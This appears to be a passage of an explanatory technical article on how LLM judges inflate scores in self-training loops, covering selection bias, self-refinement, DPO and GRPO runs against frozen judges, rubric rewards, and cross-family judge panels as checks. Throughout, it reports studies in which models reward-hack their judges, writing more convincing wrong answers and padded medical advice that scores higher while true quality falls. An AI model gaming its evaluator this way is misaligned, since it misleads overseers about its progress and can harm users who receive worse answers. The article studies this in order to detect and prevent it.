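The rerun doesn't prove that length explains the original gains. It used different prompts and a model a tenth the size, and the researchers ran it as the baseline for their own proposed method. The smaller model was also a poor judge. On a standard test of judging, Mistral-7B-Instruct picked the better answer about 60% of the time, and a version built on the plain Mistral-7B about 50%, no better than chance. Neither win rate improved much for that second version.

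### How selection makes a fixed preference grow

Suppose a judge gives one undeserved point for every 500 characters. Its average bias would be 2.2 points on answers as long as M1's and 5.1 points on answers as long as M3's. The measured gain from M1 to M3 would therefore include 2.9 points of bias, even though the judge's rule stayed the same.

Choosing the best of several answers creates bias even when the judge is right on average. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by one point. The top-scoring answer will be overrated unless the judge underrates all four, which happens one time in 16. The winner's average error is therefore 15/16 − 1/16, or about +0.9 points.

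When labeling errors come from favoring a feature such as length or a confident tone, the winning answers share that feature and training makes it more common. The next model cannot learn to reproduce random errors, because the answers that win through them have nothing in common.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the effect of selection without any training. Three open models translated sentences from Yoruba into English and graded their own translations on a 25-point scale. For the true quality, the researchers used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one, after converting its scores to the same scale. These are the points by which each model overrated its translations, depending on how many candidates it had to choose from:

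| Candidates per sentence | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Apart from one dip for Mixtral, the bias grew with the number of candidates. Sampling more answers per prompt is a common way to get better training pairs, but it also produces more answers that a biased judge overrates.

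Repeated training on a model's own text usually has little effect unless a preference pushes the model in one direction. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on text from the previous one. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs.

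Roe and colleagues also tried DPO, always preferring the latest model's answers to the original model's. The trait then often kept growing from round to round. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model, so it depended on carrying the trained weights forward as well as on the preference. Yuan and colleagues' loop also trained on preferences, which came from a judge, and started each model from the one before. Because Roe and colleagues fixed the preference in advance instead of using a judge, their result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a real loop.

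### Refinement rounds without training

A model can also inflate its own score by repeatedly revising one answer. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues had a model translate a sentence, list the errors in its translation and write a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. Under this rule, the model's own score cannot fall, even if the translation gets worse.

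A perfect translation scores 0, and the worst possible score is −25. After ten rounds of revising translations from Yoruba, the results were:

| Model | Human score, before and after | Model's own score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.9 → −0.5 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.9 → −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.6 → 0.0 |

GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points with no measurable gain in the human scores. GPT-3.5's bias rose by only 2.3 points, but the model had rated its first translations as nearly perfect, which left its score little room to rise.

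The human evidence is limited because one graduate student scored only 50 examples per model at the start and after the tenth round, all in one language pair. A sample that small could have missed a small improvement. BLEURT scores partly support the human result, since they also showed no improvement for GPT-4 and Gemini across four languages with 100 sentences each.

The revisions made the translations more fluent and easier to understand by another automatic measure, so the models may have rated them as more accurate because the English was better. When Xu and colleagues instead supplied error reports from a program with access to the correct translation, quality rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The models could therefore fix errors when given accurate information about where the errors were.

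Real progress and growing bias can also occur together. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing about 30 given words, it included every word in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its own success rose faster.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. Three people scored each version without seeing the other versions of the same essay. GPT-3.5's scores rose and then leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

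The researchers then gave the essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the model writing the essays and the model judging them were given different amounts of the history. In this experiment, most of the inflation came from the shared conversation, and a developer could have avoided it by opening a new one. Training, however, changes the answers themselves, and a fresh copy of the judge can still overrate them.

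### Self-play against a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, followed a training loop with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge could see. Qwen3-4B both answered and judged math problems from GSM8K. Zhou asked it for only a final answer and a trace of its reasoning, with its thinking mode switched off, to keep its accuracy low. Each run repeated these steps twice:

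1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. It scored every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. Zhou paired an answer that the model had accepted with one to the same question that it had rejected.
4. Zhou trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Before training, the judge passed 71.6% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions, but only 20.9% were correct. After training, averaged over three runs, it passed 93.8% and 20.2% were correct. In a longer test with five iterations and 128 questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

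#### Where the gap comes from

Let EM (exact match) be the share of answers that match the key. Let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let FNR, the false-negative rate, be the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate p adds up the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts:

p = EM·(1 − FNR) + (1 − EM)·FPR

Subtracting the accuracy, EM, gives the judge–gold gap:

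gap = p − EM = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. The formula gives a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which matches the measured figure.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and EM is largest when the judge accepts everything. The false positive rate is then 1 and the false negative rate is 0, so the gap is 1 − EM. Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but no result could violate it, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The ceiling still helps in judging risk, because a model that is right 90% of the time cannot have a gap of more than 10 points.

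The final gap was 73.5 points, close to the ceiling of about 80. But 50.7 points of it existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers. By the measured-gain identity, only the increase of about 23 points inflates the reported gain. A developer relying on this judge would have reported a 22-point improvement when accuracy had fallen by 0.7 points.

The same figures show why the model learned so little from the labels. Before training, only 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct (0.201 / 0.716). If the training questions were similar, most of the preferred answers were wrong too. Training on a pair of wrong answers can teach the model which answers the judge prefers, but not how to solve the problem.

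After training, wrong answers were more likely to pass even when the judge stayed the same. Zhou froze the original judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training, and its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, and their errors were in the arithmetic.

To test whether DPO itself caused the inflation, Zhou ran a control that used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the matching run with the judge's labels, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's verdicts therefore caused the inflation. Because even perfect labels raised accuracy by only 3 points, the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than the rising pass rate.

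#### Errors that other judges accept

Zhou showed the same answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted in one of the three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
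| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Training against one judge had made the errors more convincing to all the judges, but changing the judge would still have reduced the inflation. With accuracy at about 20%, these figures imply that the overall pass rate rose by about 5 points with Llama as the judge and about 12 with Gemma, compared with about 20 with Qwen3-4B in the same run.

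Requiring all three judges to agree did not solve the problem. After training, in the mildest of the three runs, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers and only 64% of correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers. Requiring agreement works best when judges make unrelated mistakes, but these judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

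Zhou also used the panel's verdicts as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training on the panel's verdicts had taught the model to write errors that also convinced a judge outside the panel.

#### Making the judge answer first

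The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

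The rate of 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 questions, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the model's answers, it accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

The method works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which Zhou puts at about 7%. Under the earlier instruction, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, far above that limit, so the judge could not have been checking the answers independently.

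When Zhou trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy barely changed, so the new judge prevented the inflation but did not improve the model.

### Where the inflation is smaller or absent

Zhou's main result comes from a model that was not allowed to reason at length. The same model, Qwen3-4B, was right 93% of the time when it solved the problems as a judge, but only 21% of the time when it wrote the short answers. The loop therefore trained a restricted model against a judge that could have caught nearly all its mistakes, a setup few developers would use.

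When Zhou let the models reason, their initial accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly underrated it. On difficult competition problems, where accuracy was 64%, the gap before training was 9 points.

The gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors, as long as few answers are wrong. In one of the runs with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but only about 16% of the answers were wrong to begin with. The same judge could produce a much larger gap on harder questions.

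Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, and the results varied between runs:

| Run | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% |

Three runs had significant inflation and two had none, although all five used the same method and started with a gap of about 41 points. A large initial gap therefore makes inflation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the three inflated runs, the answers became much longer, and about 40% of them hit the length limit. But with Qwen the accepted errors had become shorter, so a developer can't rely on answer length alone as a warning sign.

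The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers. Before training, it accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, so the loop had fewer convincing errors to reinforce.

#### Limits of answering first

The remedy requires a final answer that a program can compare, so a judge cannot apply it directly to essays or advice, where two good answers may have little in common. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to grading criteria or executable tests in advance, but did not test this.

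The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs per problem, and a judge picked one. When Qwen3-1.7B also served as the judge, the gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores rose from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection therefore inflated the score without any training, even though the models were free to reason.

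Making the judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap on these programs for Qwen3-8B, from 38 to 23 points at 16 candidates. It widened the gap for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, from 59 to 64 points, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

The limit on false positives also depends on how accurate the judge is on the problems the model gets wrong. In the main experiment, the judge could solve most of these because it was allowed to reason and the model was not. In an ordinary loop, the same model answers and judges, and it can reason in both roles, so the judge would probably fail on many of the same problems and could repeat the same wrong answers. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes the judge's errors are largely unrelated to the model's.

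Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048. Giving the ordinary judge the same reasoning mode and token limit would have shown how much of the benefit comes from answering first.

#### Worked solutions and frozen judges

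A follow-up study tested the effect on models that wrote out their solutions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The judges stayed frozen throughout and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. These are some of the results for the smaller model on 200 held-out problems:

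| Training judge | Answers accepted by the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations of model and judge for which Wang recorded it. Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points at any stage of training. So the inflation doesn't require short answers with the reasoning suppressed.

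One accepted solution was to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and even the 7B judge passed the solution.

The judges that were best at separating right from wrong answers before training generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end, although 12 combinations are too few for a precise estimate. With the weakest judges, the loop made the model's accuracy collapse while its score approached 100%.

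Wang also trained both models on the answer key. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one. As in Zhou's control, the judge cannot be the only reason the smaller model failed to improve.

### When a model learns from its own verdicts

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) obtained real gains by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. A separate program checked whether the answers were actually correct.

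With the most explicit of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, much like a model trained on the program's verdicts. With the other three, the model learned to trick the judge, and its reward rose while its true results got worse. The loop needed no labels for training, but the researchers still needed correct verdicts to choose a safe judge. They had repeatedly revised the successful prompt to reduce false positives, and measuring those requires a trusted check.

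They next had the model write 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and judge its own solutions. Its score on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%. The researchers checked the final answers by hand so that better formatting would not raise the score. The exam has only 20 problems, so 8 points is less than two problems per attempt. Progress then leveled off, which they attribute to the fixed judge.

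A judge can help a model become better than the judge itself. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a stronger version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and the Qwen model's score rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o could apparently recognize correct solutions to problems it often failed to solve.

How well a judge's approval predicts correctness can explain the difference from Zhou's results. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a ratio, the share of correct answers the judge accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. For Zhou's judge, that ratio was 0.964 / 0.651, or about 1.5, before training, and 28% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, the ratio was about 1.1, so an accepted answer was barely more likely to be correct than the average answer.

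On a set of simpler integrals, Simonds and colleagues' judge made each kind of error about 10% of the time, so it was about 9 times (0.9 / 0.1) as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one. The model started with an accuracy of 54%, so about 91% of accepted answers would have been correct. Training on such labels mostly pushes the model in the right direction, despite the mistakes. Checking is also easier on these tasks, since a judge can verify a Countdown solution with arithmetic and an integral by differentiating it. The false-positive rate still rose gradually during training, so the labels became less reliable even in this loop.

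Learning and inflation can be compared directly when a trusted program scores every training attempt. In *SeekJudge* (2026), agents learned to use desktop software from the verdicts of one of three judges, and a rule-based program scored the same attempts. The table shows the rise in each pass rate over 75 training steps, averaged over three applications:

| Training judge | Rise according to the judge (points) | Rise according to the program (points) | Growth in bias (points) |
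|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge's scores rose the most, but its true gain was one of the smallest. A developer choosing between these judges by the rise in their scores would have picked it, although SeekJudge's true gain was nearly twice as large. A judge can also exaggerate a model's progress while underrating the model. OS-Themis gave the agents lower scores than the program did throughout training, but became less strict relative to the program as training went on.

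A model's judgments can also improve along with its other abilities. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent received part of its reward from its own assessment of which steps had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 independently assessed the same steps, and its agreement with the agent rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, so some of that rise could come from the agent adopting mistakes that GPT-5.5 also makes.

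## Scoring the loop with independent judges

In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, answer keys revealed inflation that could not be seen from the training judges' scores alone. Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key, and expert labels for every round would cost too much. A developer can instead have a judge from another model family grade the same outputs as the training judge, and check whether the gap between the two scores grows as training continues.

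### Two judges, one set of outputs

The protocol has four steps:

1. Set aside prompts that the loop never trains on.
2. At regular checkpoints, save the model's answers to these prompts.
3. Have the training judge and at least one independent judge grade the same saved answers under the same instructions.
4. Plot both average scores and follow the distance between them.

The judges need to grade the same answers. A model writes different answers each time, so if each judge graded a fresh set, some of the difference between their scores would come from chance differences between the sets.

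Let T be the training judge's score and I the independent judge's score. Each equals the gold score plus that judge's own bias, so the gold score cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

T − I = b<sub>T</sub> − b<sub>I</sub>

The gap between the two judges' scores therefore widens by the growth in the training judge's bias minus the growth in the independent judge's bias. If the training judge's bias grows by 12 points, the gap widens by 12 when the independent judge's bias stays fixed, by 3 when it grows by 9, and not at all when it also grows by 12. A widening gap is evidence of inflation, but a steady one could mean either that the gain is real or that both biases grew equally.

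Most studies that use this protocol train models with rubrics. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for answers to one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is usually the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for plain language. An answer that lists the signs in plain language but doesn't mention emergency care scores 50%.

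In their work on Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues graded a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it only for these checks. In medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A developer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have kept training and ended up with a worse model.

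Because both judges mark every criterion, a developer can also see which kind of disagreement causes the gap between their scores. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. Careless grading would produce mistakes in both directions, so this pattern suggests that GPT-4o-mini was lenient.

The researchers' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from Claude late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The medical gain could be due to chance, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, and the one they repeated varied by more than that. In that setting,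 a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine, two runs with dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout.

### The share of new credit that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at the criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they graded answers to 300 test questions per subject and picked out the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous check. They then calculated

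exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

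Late in training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was for criteria that three other models agreed the answer had not met. Larger versions of Qwen did no better. In medicine, the rate for the 14B and 32B models also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate could rise even if the model were not exploiting the judge. Models tend to learn easy criteria first, so real improvements become rarer as training goes on. If the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate, they will make up a growing share of the new credit. The researchers' second check suggests that more than this was happening. They scored the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its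 gain. The grader, GPT-4.1, and both training judges come from OpenAI, so this test changed the criteria more than the judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels per subject. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts success at identifying passes and failures equally:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
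|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, rejecting only when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects 15% to 21% of that judge's new credits, some of the mistakes could be the panel's. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. But this holds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence than any single rate, because panel errors that stayed the same throughout training could not easily have caused it.

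The rejected credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as by giving one of two required facts. In 35% it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so the two judges may have similar weaknesses. However, GPT-5.4 described each mistake and a smaller OpenAI model sorted them, which could have made the proportions look more alike than they are.

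### Gains that shrink and gains that hold up

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the training judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score from Gemini rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini, from another model family, as the judge, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.243).

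The smaller gain doesn't prove that Gemini was biased. GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so both the judge and the outputs changed. The researchers also chose the best of ten checkpoints by Gemini's scores on the same 81 prompts. The best of ten noisy scores is usually partly lucky, so Gemini would probably have scored a fresh set of answers lower too. Having GPT-5.4-mini regrade the original answers would have isolated the effect of the judge, and choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts would have kept that luck out of the measured gain.

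In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch improved a model's written instructions and left its weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, Gemini graded the reviews against a rubric, and a language model revised the instructions to address the failures. These are the scores under each grader:

| Instructions given to Llama | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
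| Revised after Gemini's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

There was an improvement under both judges, but it was less than half as large under GPT-5.4-mini (0.16 against 0.38). The revised instructions beat the experts' version only under the judge whose feedback was used to revise them. The test used ten papers and a new set of reviews for each judge, so neither judge's ranking of the top two versions is certain.

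A gain held up better in a study from the investment company Vanguard. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The reward combined a judge's rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the automatic measure alone.

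Two judges that were not used in training, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, then graded the final answers without seeing the rubric. With three search results per question, adding the rubric to the reward raised their average score from 0.743 to 0.755. Mistral-7B's scores were consistently more than 0.2 higher than OpenCompass's, but the gains were similar under both judges, at 0.014 and 0.010. The top three results also contained the answer more often, for about 74% of questions instead of 71.9%. This share was measured by matching text against known answers, so no judge could have inflated it.

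The design of the task may explain why the gain carried over to other judges. The trained model wrote only the search query, and a separate, fixed model wrote the answer that the judges read. Training therefore had little chance to teach the model a style that judges overrate. The judges also saw the correct answer. But the gains are small, and Bansal and colleagues report no significance test. They also compared only finished models, so the study shows that one reward worked better than another but not whether the two judges' scores diverged during training.

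### New judges with the old criteria

An independent judge can apply a rubric correctly and still report a gain that isn't real, because the rubric may leave out part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with the medical model trained by the strong judge. They asked their three panel models to compare its answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

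When grading without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, the panel models rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The instructions may have contributed to this result, because the judges were instructed to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favors the starting model's shorter answers.

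The model could score higher on the rubrics while getting worse because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is far easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

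The same omission limits the *self-internalization gap*, a warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues propose and that requires no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable it finds those answers once they remove the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write answers that meet the rubric. It followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it stopped improving at around the time the panel's score did. The gap can therefore show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but it can't show when the rubric rewards the wrong things. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model when grading without the rubric.

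#### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured both effects with one judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, as the training judge. They scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* used the detailed checklist for each question, which resembles the rubrics used in training. *Appropriateness* used a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly says the person needs emergency care. None of these criteria appeared in training.

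| Judge | Coverage, before and after training | Physician criteria, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (independent) | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite (same family as the training judge) | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna (independent) | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |

A developer who replaced the training judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but kept the checklists would have reported a gain of 5.5 points. With the same judge and the physician criteria, the result was a loss of 28.1 points. In this case, changing the criteria affected the result more than changing the judge.

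The choice of judge still affected how bad the result looked. Under Doubao-lite, the relative of the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points, about three times the gain under DeepSeek, and the score on the physician criteria fell by only 8.2 points. Although both judges graded the same answers, the gap between their scores on the physician criteria grew by 19.9 points. The share of positively weighted physician criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after, depending on the run. An evaluation that used only a related judge would have shown a decline on the physician criteria but missed most of it.

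After training, the model's answers were about four times as long, and important advice was easy to miss. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. But length alone doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers trained the model with a lower length limit, its answers were 42% shorter, but it scored 27.1 on the physician criteria, almost the same as with the higher limit.

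The researchers blame the ordinary weighted sum used to score rubrics, because it lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Before any training, they tested the reward for this flaw by editing the starting model's answers. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any developer can run this test before paying for a training run.

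The researchers then changed only the scoring rule, giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. The score on the physician criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with conditions for failure, and it scored 36.8. Part of that test is circular, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the descriptions and judged the results. The circularity seems to have had little effect, since using descriptions written by Doubao-lite instead changed the score by less than 2 points in a single run, and the simpler method raised the score without any rewriting. Neither method brought the model back to its starting score of 54.1.

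Model judges rather than physicians graded the answers for all these scores, using physicians' criteria. On a separate set with physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the labels was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. Its agreement was lowest on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 for the average physician, which is a concern because training makes the answers much longer.

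Independent judges can also disagree about what counts as a better answer. When two of them compared the models' answers without any rubric, the starting model won these shares of the comparisons that had a clear winner:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, DeepSeek almost always preferred the trained model, while the other judge almost always preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek gave more credit for completeness. A third judge would have broken the tie, but a developer still has to decide first how much completeness should count and write that into the criteria.

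### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A panel of judges is less likely than one judge to be misled by a single model's quirks, but extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n judges with unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of judges*:

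n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 the panel is worth all k votes, and with ρ = 1 it is worth one. For nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391,

n<sub>eff</sub> = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The nine judges reduce random error by about as much as two independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, because n<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here. Four judges with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to 3.08 independent judges, so a small, varied panel can reduce random error more than a large, similar one. Choosing judges from different developers may not be enough to lower the correlation, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes even across developers.

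The correlation ρ in the formula is between the judges' errors, not their scores. Two perfect judges would give identical scores because both would score the answers correctly. But agreement alone can't show whether judges are accurate, so estimating ρ requires trusted labels that show when each judge is wrong.

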